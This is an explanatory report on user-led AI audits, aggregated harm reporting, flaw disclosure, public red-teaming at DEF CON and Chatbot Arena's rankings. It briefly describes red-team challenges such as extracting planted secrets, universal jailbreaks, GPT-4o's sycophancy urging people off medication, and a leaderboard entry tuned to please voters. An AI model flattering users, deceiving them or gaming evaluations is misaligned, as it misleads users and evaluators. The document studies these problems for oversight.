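Lam, Gordon and colleagues asked 17 people without technical training to audit Perspective with the tool. An audit covering several topics took about half an hour. The researchers could compare the results with earlier audits by technical experts. *Anyone Can Audit! Users Can Lead Their Own Algorithmic Audits with IndieLabel*, by Lam, Pan and colleagues, summarises the experts' findings, including that Perspective gave higher toxicity scores to text that mentioned race or gender or used phrases associated with African American English.

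The 17 participants independently found the same sorts of problems as earlier audits, and also reported faults that those audits had rarely mentioned. Perspective was too lenient on veiled hate that reinforces a stigma, and too strict on reclaimed slurs and on discussion of sensitive subjects such as sexual assault. A later expert audit, *Lost in Moderation* (2025), found that commercial moderation services both over- and under-moderate hate speech aimed at particular groups, which is broadly consistent with the users' complaints.

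Some participants objected to a slur for people with an intellectual disability only when the writer meant it as an insult, while others thought the word had no place in their community. More labelling won't settle a disagreement like this, because both sides understand the comment. Lam argues that developers should see such differences and then decide openly which view the system will follow.

The study shows that people without technical training can produce an organised critique of a whole system in less than an hour. It involved only seventeen people and one much-studied service, so it can't show how many faults such audits would miss elsewhere. The method is also hard to transfer. Lam thinks that developers could adapt it to social media feeds or software that rates job applicants, but anyone outside the company would first have to obtain a suitable dataset. Chatbots are a further problem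 because, while Perspective gives each comment one score, a chatbot can produce any number of replies to any number of questions, which leaves no fixed list of items to predict ratings for.

Auditors also still had few ways to get the developer to act on their findings. Lam, Pan and colleagues later released IndieLabel to the public with the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, a non-profit. Users could send reports to the alliance's AI Vulnerability Database, a public record with no power over Google, whose offshoot Jigsaw provides Perspective. *Lost in Moderation* notes that Perspective falls outside the European Union's Digital Services Act, which supports outside audits of large platforms. Lam acknowledges that without the company's cooperation, auditors have to rely on public pressure, as Twitter's users did.

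### WeAudit and image generators

*WeAudit* (2025) presents a system of the same name for auditing AI models that turn text into pictures. It guides users through the kind of testing that Twitter's users improvised and gives them a place to check each other's results. It doesn't make predictions as IndieLabel does, because IndieLabel's method cannot easily handle these models' open-ended output.

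WeAudit's workflow has six activities: explore, inspect, reflect, report, discuss and verify. Suppose a user suspects that a model draws nearly all nurses as women. She explores by trying prompts about nurses and other jobs, then inspects the pictures for a pattern. She reflects on whether the pattern is harmful and to whom, and writes a report with the prompts and pictures as evidence. Other users can discuss the report and verify it. The activities form two overlapping loops, one for investigating and one for deliberating, so a comment from another user may lead her to try new prompts. WeAudit also shows users worked examples and what others have already explored.

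*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) describes a main study in which 45 users spent three weeks auditing Stable Diffusion, an open-source image model, and reflected on the experience. According to the paper, the users found subtle failures that would otherwise have gone unnoticed. AI practitioners considered the users' reports actionable and were interested in adding them to their regular evaluations.

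A repaired model would be stronger evidence that the reports are useful than interest in them is. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) describes a wide gap between research on user audits and what companies do.

### Dividing the work between people and AI agents

WeAudit users still have to think of prompts themselves, and the possibilities are practically unlimited. Software can generate prompts and score the responses with almost no human help, but Park and colleagues argue that such systems miss harms specific to one subject and may share the blind spots of the models they test. They therefore designed Human-Agent Audit Collaboration (HAAC), a workflow that assigns each part of an audit to software, a person helped by an AI agent, or a person alone.

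They tried it on shopping assistants, which are chatbots that recommend products. These are a good test of human judgement because whether an answer is harmful depends on the product, the marketplace's rules and what the customer does next. For example, if the assistant invents a feature, a customer may buy a product that doesn't have it.

HAAC has four agents. While the auditor chats with the shopping assistant, a Scenario Generator suggests things to try, and the auditor decides which to use and how to continue. A Detector then marks possible failures in the conversation, and the auditor decides which are real. A Report Generator drafts the report for the auditor to edit and submit. A Synthesizer combines reports from many audits on a dashboard, where company staff decide which findings deserve attention.

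In the first study, 71 auditors worked both with and without the agents. The average share of attempts that made the assistant fail rose from 4.0% without the agents to 14.2% with them, and individual auditors tried a wider range of attacks. That is a large improvement, though about six in seven attempts with the agents still didn't make the assistant fail. Auditors had either all of the agents or none, so these averages don't show how much each agent contributed.

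The help affected what auditors tried and how carefully they judged the results. Suggested scenarios introduced them to new strategies but could also narrow their later attempts. Many auditors accepted the Detector's verdicts and the drafted reports with few changes. HAAC gives the auditor the final decision on every failure, but an auditor who routinely approves the Detector's verdicts adds little judgement of her own. If the Detector is wrong, her approval makes the mistake look like a human finding. This matters more in a user audit than in an engineering test, because a user audit is meant to collect the user's own view of what counts as harm.

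Park and colleagues then showed the audit records to four practitioners who work on responsible AI. Beyond a summary of the failures, they wanted to know which areas the auditors had covered, how the auditors had produced each finding, and whether the same attack still worked after a repair. The practitioners also treated the auditing agents as systems that somebody must test and maintain. These requirements are demanding for volunteers, but software can meet some of them by automatically saving every prompt, suggestion and edit.

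Industry had much more influence on the design than users did. Park and colleagues based the division of labour on earlier research and on 15 consultations with three practitioners in online commerce, and three co-authors work for eBay. Industry's influence probably made the reports more useful to their recipients, but it also meant that specialists decided which judgements to leave to ordinary users.

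### Which faults users find, and who does the work

These studies suggest that non-experts are best at finding faults that take knowledge of a language, a community or a situation to notice. Shen and colleagues describe a company team that spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software, but learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". In another of their cases, a Persian-speaking engineer noticed that Google Translate turned "condolences" into "congratulations" when the message was for people in certain countries, such as Lebanon. A monolingual expert in machine learning could have tested the system for a long time without noticing the error. The reclaimed slurs that IndieLabel's users reported are a similar case.

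Users' experience also limits what they look for. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) found that it was valuable for people to work out the results together, and that their searches for algorithmic bias were guided by biases they had met in their own lives. A group of people with similar experiences may therefore all miss the same fault.

Users are less able to establish how often a fault occurs or what causes it. In one case described by Shen and colleagues, a technology entrepreneur's Apple Card had a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the higher credit score. That was a good reason to investigate, but one couple's experience isn't enough to show that the lender treated women differently. IndieLabel partly solves this problem by putting an individual complaint next to thousands of predicted ratings.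 WeAudit lets other users repeat a finding, which makes a fluke less likely, but measuring how often the fault occurs in ordinary use requires reports or conversations from many users.

Ordinary users also seem to be weak at deliberate attacks, given their 4.0% success rate without help in HAAC. The low rate could also mean that the shopping assistant had few faults to find. Nobody has a complete list of a generative model's faults, so there is no way to count how many the users missed.

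High agreement between users is useful when they are checking a fact, such as whether a prompt produces the reported picture. It is less useful when they are judging harm, because an organiser who kept only the findings that most people endorsed could discard a fault that affects a small group. A report filtered this way would omit the IndieLabel disagreement about the disability slur.

All these audits take people's time. *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (Kingsley, 2023) summarises a study of how users shared the work in four audits they had organised themselves. Park and colleagues drew partly on that study to describe the roles in an audit. Tools can reduce this work considerably. IndieLabel users provide 20 ratings instead of thousands, but only because other people had already rated the comments in Perspective's training data.

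The burden of handling abusive material is harder to reduce. Auditors may have to read it or invent it, and Park and colleagues count psychological harm among the main problems of human auditing. The users who best understand a slur are often the people it insults, so the work of auditing hate speech falls most heavily on those who have already had to put up with it. An agent can draft the offensive prompts so that auditors don't have to, but they still have to read the model's replies to judge them.

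## Collecting and testing reports from users

Measuring how often a fault occurs takes evidence from many people. Most will never carry out an audit, but many do complain. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and users soon posted examples of it endorsing conspiracy theories and encouraging people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that it did so partly because Twitter's likes and reposts gave a rough count of how many people had the same problem.

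The examples were also funny or alarming enough to spread. Around the same time, people on Reddit described severe "spiritual delusions" that had developed over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT, but no such quick reversal followed. That problem was harder to fix because the April update could not explain all of it. Dai and colleagues suspect that a collection of individual stories was also weaker evidence that something was wrong with the system.

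### How aggregated reporting works

Dai and colleagues propose a more dependable method, aggregated individual reporting, which is a permanent system for collecting people's bad experiences with one AI system and looking for patterns in them. Anyone the AI system affects can report, which could include relatives of ChatGPT users or patients whose medical appointments are written up by an AI tool. The administrator who collects the reports could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outsider such as a charity or government agency.

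Each report describes a specific experience, which may be a single reply or something that developed over weeks. It might contain the transcript, the date, some facts about the user and how serious she thought the problem was. A report about a chatbot should also include the exact version and whether she used the app or the API, since behaviour can differ between them. In *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), developers said they need such details to fix a flaw, but most of the reporting forms in the study collect only the model's name.

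The administrator pools the reports by counting them or, if they are free text, by using software to group similar ones. It also decides what pattern would justify action. A hospital might look for repeated mistakes about medicines that patients take on a schedule, then warn its doctors and tell the manufacturer. A developer might restore the previous version of its model. A charity can't change the model, so it would have to publicize the problem or help bring a legal case.

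Unlike an ordinary complaints service, a system for collecting user reports about AI models looks for patterns across the reports. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, forwards each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond. This can help the person who complained, but academics had to analyse the complaints together to find wider problems. By contrast, the staff of VAERS, the American database of suspected vaccine side effects, rarely need to resolve a single report and instead watch for side effects that people report unusually often.

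### Accountability after release

Most research on democratic AI concerns development, such as how the public could help write a model's rules. Dai and colleagues compare this to an election, which they argue is only part of democracy. Citizens must also be able to object to what a government does after the election and withdraw their consent, and their objections must have some effect. Similarly, people who live with an AI system should be able to hold its operators accountable after its release by raising problems together and having them taken seriously.

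The analogy is weakest on power. Voters can remove a government, but people who report a chatbot can only press the company to change it, and Dai and colleagues accept that the company may refuse. Their own examples had mixed results. In 2020 and 2021, volunteers used a browser extension from Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. The reports showed that YouTube's recommendations were disproportionately responsible for people watching these videos, and that people outside the English-speaking world fared worst. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything. FairFare, which pools data on ride-hailing drivers' pay, had more success. Drivers used its figures to organise, and Dai and colleagues credit it with a direct effect on legislation.

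### What a gap in reports can prove

Suppose a chatbot has 200,000 users, 20,000 of whom write to it in Somali. In one month, the Somali-language users file 60 reports of harmful replies and the other 180,000 users file 240. That is 3 reports per 1,000 Somali-language users and 1.33 per 1,000 other users, so the Somali-language users report harmful replies 2.25 times as often.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on statistics, uses a slightly different measure. It divides a group's share of the reports by its share of the users. Group A files 20% of the reports and makes up 10% of the users, which gives 2. The result is lower than 2.25 because this measure compares group A with all users, including group A itself.

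Neither number shows that the chatbot treats Somali speakers worse. Imagine that it harmed 2,000 people in total and that only people it harmed filed reports. Each row below would produce exactly the same 60 and 240 reports:

| Readiness to report | Harmed in group A | Share of them who report | Harmed among others | Share of them who report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same in both groups | 400 (2.0%) | 15% | 1,600 (0.9%) | 15% |
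| Higher in group A | 200 (1.0%) | 30% | 1,800 (1.0%) | 13.3% |
| Much higher in group A | 100 (0.5%) | 60% | 1,900 (1.1%) | 12.6% |

In the first row, the chatbot harms Somali speakers 2.25 times as often as the other group. In the second, it harms both groups equally often, and in the third, it harms Somali speakers less often.

Dai and colleagues deal with this by making the assumption explicit. Call a group's over-representation among reports β, and let b be the most by which its number of reports per case of harm could exceed the average. Then:

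true relative risk ≥ β / b

Relative risk here means the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If group A files at most 25% more reports per case than average, its relative risk is at least 2 / 1.25 = 1.6. If it might file twice as many, as in the second row, the bound falls to 2 / 2 = 1, and the gap doesn't show that the group's risk is above average. An administrator can't determine b from the reports alone and would need other evidence, such as a survey asking people whether they had a harmful reply and whether they reported it.

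### Testing while reports arrive

Group A's large share of reports could also be a coincidence. An ordinary significance test at the 5% level limits the risk of a false alarm to 1 in 20 if it is run only once. An administrator who repeated the test after every new report, and stopped at the first positive result, would almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually. Waiting a year to test once would avoid this but leave people exposed to any real fault during that year.

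One solution in the companion paper treats the test as a series of bets. The administrator starts with £1 and, before each report, bets that it will come from group A. Her money grows by 45% if it does and shrinks by 5% if it doesn't. These odds are fair if group A files 10% of reports, because 0.1 × 1.45 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1. If group A's true share is 10% or less, the money doesn't grow on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance of it ever reaching £20 is no more than 1 in 20. That holds however often she checks, so she can raise an alarm as soon as the money reaches £20.

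After the 300 reports in the example, the £1 has grown to more than £21,000. If group A's reports came in steadily, the money would reach £20 after about 90 reports. Chance is therefore a poor explanation for group A's large share.

In general, each report multiplies the money by 1 + λ(x − βμ). Here x is 1 if the report comes from the group and 0 otherwise, μ is the group's share of users, β is the over-representation the administrator will tolerate, and λ is the size of the bet. The example uses μ = 0.1, β = 1 and λ = 0.5. Dai and colleagues' version adjusts λ after each report to detect real differences sooner.

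Testing many groups at once makes a false alarm more likely. Multiplying the target by the number of groups corrects for this, so with 100 groups the target would be £2,000 instead of £20. Group A would then reach the target after about 230 reports instead of 90, a modest increase for checking 100 groups.

The administrator sets β to 2 to allow for group A being up to twice as ready to report. The same 300 reports now reduce the £1 to less than a penny, and the test raises no alarm.

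### Results on vaccines and mortgages

Dai and colleagues tried these tests on old VAERS reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after Covid-19 vaccination, where other research had already found the answer. They went through the reports in date order, divided people into 29 groups by age and sex, and set β to 2, assuming that no group files false reports at more than twice the population's average reporting rate. The betting test picked out men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March 2021, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241 reports, on 8 May. Published studies later confirmed the risk to young men. The comparison slightly favours the test, because Dai and colleagues already knew which side effect to look for.

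Problems were harder to detect in mortgage lending. Dai and colleagues used 2019 applications to three large American lenders to simulate complaints from people whose applications had failed, looking for groups whose financially healthy applicants were refused unusually often. With β at 1.2, the betting test needed about 400 to 640 complaints on average to raise its first alarm, depending on who complained. With β at 1.8 it needed roughly 4,600 to 16,400, so allowing for larger differences in readiness to report can require many more complaints.

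Complaints could also lead a test to flag the wrong groups. In one simulation, the applicants in the worst financial position complained most, and a quicker, approximate test with β at 1.6 flagged groups whose true risk was on average only 5% above normal. Those groups did file more than their share of the complaints, but mostly about refusals that the test was not meant to find.

Both trials had data on the size of each group, which an outsider studying ChatGPT would lack. Official figures show roughly how many people of each age and sex received a vaccine, and American lenders' data on applicants is public. Without knowing how many ChatGPT users speak Somali, nobody can tell whether 60 reports from Somali speakers is a lot. The developer could estimate that number from its own records, while a charity would have to run a survey or persuade the company to share its figures.

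### Where people can report in 2026

Dai and colleagues know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI. The thumbs-down button in a chatbot sends feedback to the developer, and outsiders can't see how many people press it or why. OpenAI also has a web form for reporting content, which Longpre and colleagues compared with 11 other reporting systems and proposals. Of the 12, three allowed anonymous reports, eight shared or coordinated reports with other affected organisations, and nine had a route to publication. OpenAI's form was the only one that offered none of these.

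Developers' security programmes have clearer procedures, but they often exclude complaints about what a model says. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 39% of vendors either dismissed AI-related reports or had no reporting channel, and another 44% had policies that didn't mention AI. Vendors concentrated on technical vulnerabilities, although most real-world incidents involved unsafe content. Someone who sees a chatbot reinforcing their brother's delusions therefore has fewer places to report it than someone who finds a way to steal data.

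Incident databases are public and accept reports about any company. The AI Incident Database takes submissions from anyone and mostly records events that have appeared in the news, while the OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news stories automatically. These databases are useful for learning what has gone wrong, but they are hard to use for estimating how often a particular model fails, because some entries describe faults in how people behaved. One entry, for example, concerns police in New Orleans using banned facial recognition software.

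Flaws often affect several companies' models at once, yet reports often go to a single vendor, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*. In *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*, Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate that telling a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a day or more of filling in forms. Their free website, FLARE-AI, produces one standard report for many recipients. It has up to 30 questions, six of them required, and hides those that don't apply. In July 2026 it was still a demonstration that delivered reports to only a few organisations. It also keeps no central store of reports, so only the recipients could count how many people had the same problem.

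Leaving aside duties in law, the main channels compare as follows:

| Channel | Can the public see reports? | Must anyone answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback buttons and OpenAI's content form | No | No |
| Developers' security programmes | Sometimes, after disclosure | Only as far as the programme's own terms promise |
| AI Incident Database | Yes | No |
| FLARE-AI | Only if the reporter or a recipient publishes | No |

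WeAudit's reports also reach other users, but developers have no obligation to answer them.

### Protection for people who look for flaws

Looking for flaws can break a company's terms of service and expose the tester to legal threats. According to the Knight Institute's *Responsible AI Regulation Supporting Independent Researchers*, Longpre and 33 co-authors called on developers in 2025 to protect independent researchers and improve how they receive researchers' reports. They proposed a standard report form and rules of good faith borrowed from cybersecurity. Testers would have to avoid harming users, protect privacy and report responsibly, according to Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws*.

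HackerOne, which runs bug-reporting programmes, introduced a legal promise along these lines in January 2026. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that organisations adopting it agree not to sue good-faith AI researchers, to exempt them from some restrictive terms, and to support them if others bring claims over authorised research. The promise covers only systems that the organisation owns or controls. If a flaw affects five companies' chatbots and only two of the companies have adopted the promise, a researcher still takes a risk by testing the other three.

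### Why security holes and behavioural flaws get different treatment

Someone who has found a flaw must also decide whether to warn the developer before telling the public. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, whose current version dates from August 2026, has different rules on this for security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

Transluce calls something a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious people could soon use it to do real harm, and a specific fix is feasible. One example is a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets past a model's safeguards on almost any subject. Transluce generally tells the developer first, since publishing the trick right away would help attackers before the developer could stop them. For systems already in public use, it generally waits no more than 60 days before publishing, so the developer can't keep the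 report secret indefinitely. The deadline can be extended if both sides agree and the developer is making a real effort to fix the problem.

The case for secrecy is usually weaker for behavioural flaws, which include sycophancy, manipulation and poor responses to mental illness. There may be no quick fix to wait for, attackers gain little from learning that a chatbot flatters people, and users can protect themselves by choosing a different product. Transluce therefore decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. Some flaws will be hard to classify. For instance, a prompt that reliably makes a chatbot encourage self-harm shows a behavioural flaw, but a bully could send it to a victim.

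The policy has several exceptions. Transluce may keep some test prompts secret so that it can later check whether a developer has fixed the general problem or only the published examples. It may give no warning to companies that retaliate against researchers. It also accepts that a confidentiality agreement, signed in return for special access, could prevent it from following the policy.

### False, repeated and organised reports

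Some reports will be wrong because people misremember, misunderstand or lie. The β / b formula can allow for this, since b counts every report a group files, true or false, but the administrator still has to guess how large b could be. Checking a random sample of reports against their transcripts would improve the guess. Paying only for reports that prove correct might discourage false ones, but it could also attract people mainly interested in the money.

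Duplicate reports need more care in aggregated reporting than in a security programme. A company needs to hear about a software bug only once, but in aggregated reporting a second report of the same problem is valuable evidence, though only if it comes from a different person. A developer could limit each account to one report per problem. To do the same, an outside administrator would have to identify its reporters, which is hard to combine with anonymity. If people send one FLARE-AI report to several databases, anyone who later merges the databases must also avoid counting it more than once.

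Organised campaigns are a more serious threat because a few people can distort the results. Group A would have filed about 27 reports if it had reported at the same rate as everyone else, so 33 people acting together could create the entire gap. Dai and colleagues compare this danger to "review bombing", in which crowds flood a website with hostile reviews. An administrator could look for bursts of similar wording, but honest people organise too. A support group for relatives of deluded users might tell all its members about the reporting form on the same evening, and discarding their reports would exclude the people the system is meant to serve.

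A safer remedy is to treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. With VAERS, an unusual number of reports leads to more research, and the reports alone don't show whether a vaccine caused the side effect. For a chatbot, the administrator could rerun the reported prompts or ask an independent tester to look for the same behaviour. Either check works only if the reported version is still available.

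Low participation may be a bigger problem than fraud. People won't report if they don't know about the system or find the form tiresome. Publishing running totals could encourage reporting by showing people that others have had the same experience, but it could also draw attention towards problems that are already widely reported and away from rarer ones.

### Keeping conversations private

The transcript is often the best evidence in a report, but also the part that reveals the most personal information. It may contain a user's medical history or the names of people who never agreed to appear in it. Moore and colleagues checked their chat logs for such details by hand, which would be impractical for a system receiving thousands of reports.

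FLARE-AI lets people create and download a report without giving their identity or storing anything on its servers. This protects them until they send the report, because every recipient then has a copy. A recipient that collects many reports also becomes a target for attackers looking for flaws that nobody has fixed. Some evidence is illegal to possess, notably sexual images of children, including ones made by AI. FLARE-AI asks about such evidence at the start and directs people to the proper authorities instead of accepting the report. Only one of the 12 existing systems gave any guidance on handling it.

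Another way to protect privacy is to collect less. The betting test requires only a list of the groups each reporter belongs to, so it can raise an alarm without transcripts. But without them, nobody could tell what the chatbot had said or whether the reports were true. An administrator could start by collecting a short description and a few facts about the reporter, then ask a random sample of reporters for their transcripts if the alarm went off. Most reporters would never have to hand over a conversation, and the administrator could use the sample to estimate how many reports were true.

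## Public red-teaming, crowd voting and community-written tests

Complaints arrive only after something has gone wrong, and they cover only what users happened to be doing. Organisers can instead ask many people to make a model misbehave, vote on which of two answers is better, or write down what a good answer should contain so that software can check for it.

### Red-teaming at DEF CON

In May 2023 the White House announced that leading AI developers would open their chatbots to public testing at DEF CON, the world's largest annual hacker conference. According to the organisers, about 2,200 people took part that August and held more than 17,000 conversations with models from eight companies. Each participant had 50 minutes at a laptop and a list of 21 challenges. One was to make a chatbot reveal a secret number the organisers had planted, and others were to draw out false claims or biased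 statements. The organisers hid which company's model was answering. Participants who thought they had succeeded submitted the conversation, and graders awarded points if it met the terms of the challenge.

Participants got the models to make arithmetic mistakes, state falsehoods as fact, give away planted secrets and repeat stereotypes. One student got a chatbot to agree that nine plus ten is 21.

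A graded conversation is good evidence that a model can fail in a certain way. The event couldn't show how often ordinary users meet the same failure, because participants were trying to cause it. Dividing successes by attempts wouldn't fairly measure which faults are most serious either, since people chose their own challenges and had a reason to pick the easy ones. The 50-minute limit favoured faults that show up quickly, so a chatbot that draws someone into a delusion over several weeks could have passed every challenge.

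### Later public exercises

Organisers have since run narrower events. Adversarial Nibbler, which began in July 2023, asked the public to find harmless-looking requests that made image generators produce harmful pictures, and to label the harm. In January 2024 the AI Democracy Projects gathered election specialists to put voters' questions to five leading models, and the specialists judged about half of the answers inaccurate. This exercise came closer to a measurement than anything from DEF CON, because the testers asked ordinary questions and rated every answer. But it covered only a small set of questions, and experts wrote them.

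Governments have run red-teaming exercises too. In late 2024, Singapore's media and technology regulator brought in more than 300 people from nine Asian countries to look for cultural bias in four models, in English and in regional languages. They found stereotypes in both the English and the regional-language responses.

NIST, the American standards agency, held a red-teaming exercise in October 2024 with Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that had helped organise the DEF CON challenge. WIRED reported in August 2025 that the teams found 139 new ways to make AI systems misbehave, along with weaknesses in the agency's guidance on testing AI, but that NIST had not published the results.

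### Two purposes for public feedback

Researchers observed the DEF CON challenge and interviewed 28 people who practise or teach red-teaming, some of them amateurs. They call the temporary groups that form around such events "experimental publics" and distinguish two purposes that public feedback can serve.

Engineers use instrumental feedback to improve a system. They reduce what people tell them to a usable form, such as a dataset of failures or the rate at which a model refuses harmless requests. Deliberative feedback is part of public oversight, where a single bad answer starts a wider discussion about what the technology is for, who controls it and what people want from it. The researchers don't rank one purpose above the other.

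They place Adversarial Nibbler at the instrumental end and a February 2024 event in Greenwood, a historically Black district of Tulsa, Oklahoma, at the deliberative end. Participants in Greenwood tried to find faults but also explored how they might use AI in areas of Black life. DEF CON combined the two approaches, with challenges that were set by experts and open to the public.

The distinction helps in judging whether an event succeeded. If 200 people all find a fault that the developer already knew about, the developer learns little, but the participants may learn a great deal. Sometimes the developer gains more than the participants do. A community college student at DEF CON worried that companies were collecting participants' data, which she thought was worth more to the companies than the feedback, while looking good for having invited the public. Someone at the Tulsa event thought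 most people there were beginners and the material was too advanced for them. Another interviewee, who had helped to organise a community event, said the public doesn't care about the details of how AI is built and just wants protection. If she is right, many people would be content with instrumental feedback, provided somebody acts on it.

### How blind voting works

Voting requires much less of each participant. Chatbot Arena, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched in 2023, is a free website where a visitor types a question and receives answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and only then learns which models wrote the answers. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) explains that visitors keep supplying new questions, whereas a fixed exam goes out of date. The site became LMArena and then, in January 2026, Arena. By June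 2026, it had collected more than 82 million votes.

Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that statisticians also apply to sport. It gives every model a rating, R, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

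If the ratings are equal, the exponent is 0 and each model has a 50% chance. To find the gap that corresponds to a 60% win rate, turn the rate into odds, 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and solve for the difference:

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(1.5) = 400 × 0.176 ≈ 70 points

A computer then looks for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. The 400 comes from chess and only sets the scale. Arena also adds 1,000 to every rating, which puts them in the familiar range of chess ratings without changing the gaps between them.

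The formula can compare models that voters have never compared directly. If A is 70 points above B, and B is 70 above C, then A is 140 above C and should beat it about 69% of the time. This works only if voters' preferences rank the models in a single order. Voters might prefer A to B for its jokes, B to C for its code and C to A for its brevity, and no set of ratings could represent that. Every pair of models must also be linked by some chain of comparisons.

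The site first used Elo, the chess rating system, which adjusts ratings after each result. It switched to Bradley-Terry in December 2023, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that this made the ratings much more stable and their margins of error more precise.

### The dispute over private testing

A high leaderboard position brings publicity, which gives developers a reason to seek one. In April 2025 Meta's Llama 4 did very well on the leaderboard, but Meta had entered a different version from the one it released for download. The site's operators said in a statement, reproduced by the software developer Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the leaderboard version to appeal to human voters.

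*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), published later that month, analysed two million votes on 243 models and found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4. The site let developers enter unreleased models under false names and see the scores without publishing them, so a developer could test many versions and release the one that did best.

This raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good, because every score is partly luck. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model and each score has a margin of error of ±20 points. On average, the luckiest copy will score about 20 points above its true strength. If more votes reduce the margin to ±10, that gap falls to about 10 points.

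Singh and colleagues tried a small version of this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a model without telling the operators. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

They also found large differences in how much data developers received. When a visitor's question goes to a developer's model, the developer can record it and use it for training. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models shared 29.7%. On its busiest day, a single model from either company appeared in up to 34% of the votes, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Singh and colleagues tested whether the data was useful by training a model on different mixtures. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased the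 model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% on ArenaHard, a test built from the site's questions, but had limited benefit on other tasks.

The site had also stopped showing 205 of the 243 models to voters, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. Removing models can break the chains of comparison that the ratings depend on. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models appear on the leaderboard, and they say their experience entering those models prompted the study.

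### The operators' reply

Arena disputed much of this. It said its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many versions as the site had room for, and that large companies entered more because they built more. The scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error, so Arena considered the difference statistical noise. It also objected that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed questions marked by an AI judge, so a gain there doesn't prove a gain among human voters.

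Singh and colleagues and Arena disagreed mainly about the size of the advantage. Singh and colleagues had simulated it and gave two inconsistent figures, about 100 points from testing 10 versions and about 50 from testing 20. Arena replied that such figures depend entirely on how much variation the researchers choose to put into the simulation. It estimated an advantage of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, which would shrink to nothing as new visitors voted on the released model.

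Arena is right that new votes remove an advantage that comes from luck, but they don't remove the advantage of choosing the version that best suits voters' tastes. Arena counts that as a real improvement, because it thinks a good test should help developers find their best model. But the Llama 4 episode showed that a version made to please voters can differ from the one people get. Willison also argued that the operators' first response missed the most interesting problem, which was that letting companies hide their other scores encourages them to game the system and deprives everyone else of useful information.

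Arena and the researchers disagreed about open models' share mostly because they differed on what counts as open. Arena complained that the researchers had put the share at only 8.8%, and said the true figure was 40.9%. The published paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and 29.7% for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6%.

### The leaderboard in late 2026

The operators have accepted some of the criticism. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model that developers tested before release carries a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on the public version. A public list records every model retired from voting. A developer who wants a score on launch day must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical.

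The policy does not include Singh and colleagues' most important demand, that the site publish every private score. Developers can still test several versions, receive the results in private and withdraw any they dislike. The policy sets no fixed limit on the number of versions, although the researchers had suggested three at a time. Arena still gives developers the conversations from these tests to help them improve their models.

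Small advantages matter more now because the leading models are so close. In the last week of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led the main ranking with 1,527 points and the tenth model had 1,501, according to ITHome's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary on a Chinese technology site. By the formula above, that 26-point gap means the leader would win about 54 votes in 100 against the tenth. Only 11 points separated third place from tenth, the same number that Arena estimates 50 private tests could add to a score. The order alone therefore suggests differences that the votes can't support, but Arena now shows a range of possible positions beside each rank, calculated from the margins of error.

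The site became a company in April 2025 and that September began selling evaluations to businesses, including the developers it ranks. The Next Web (2026) reported that investors valued it at nearly $2 billion in January 2026, and by June its sales had reached an annual rate of $100 million. The leaderboard is no longer the academic project that people originally came to trust, though this doesn't show that any ranking is biased.

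### Why the preferred answer may be false or unsafe

A vote records which answer a visitor liked. She may not know whether that answer is true, especially if she asked the question to learn the answer, and few people will spend half an hour checking sources before they vote.

In July 2026 Arena tried to measure the difference. It used AI search agents to check more than two million factual claims from the models' answers, and found that a model's truthfulness was only weakly related to how well it did in the voting. Most of the top models lost points as Arena gave accuracy more weight in the ranking. A long answer full of facts can look thorough and win the vote despite several errors, while a model that declines to answer makes no false claims but usually loses. Visitors can now switch on a ranking that gives accuracy a weight of 25%, but the default still uses votes alone. The accuracy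 scores also depend on the AI that does the checking.

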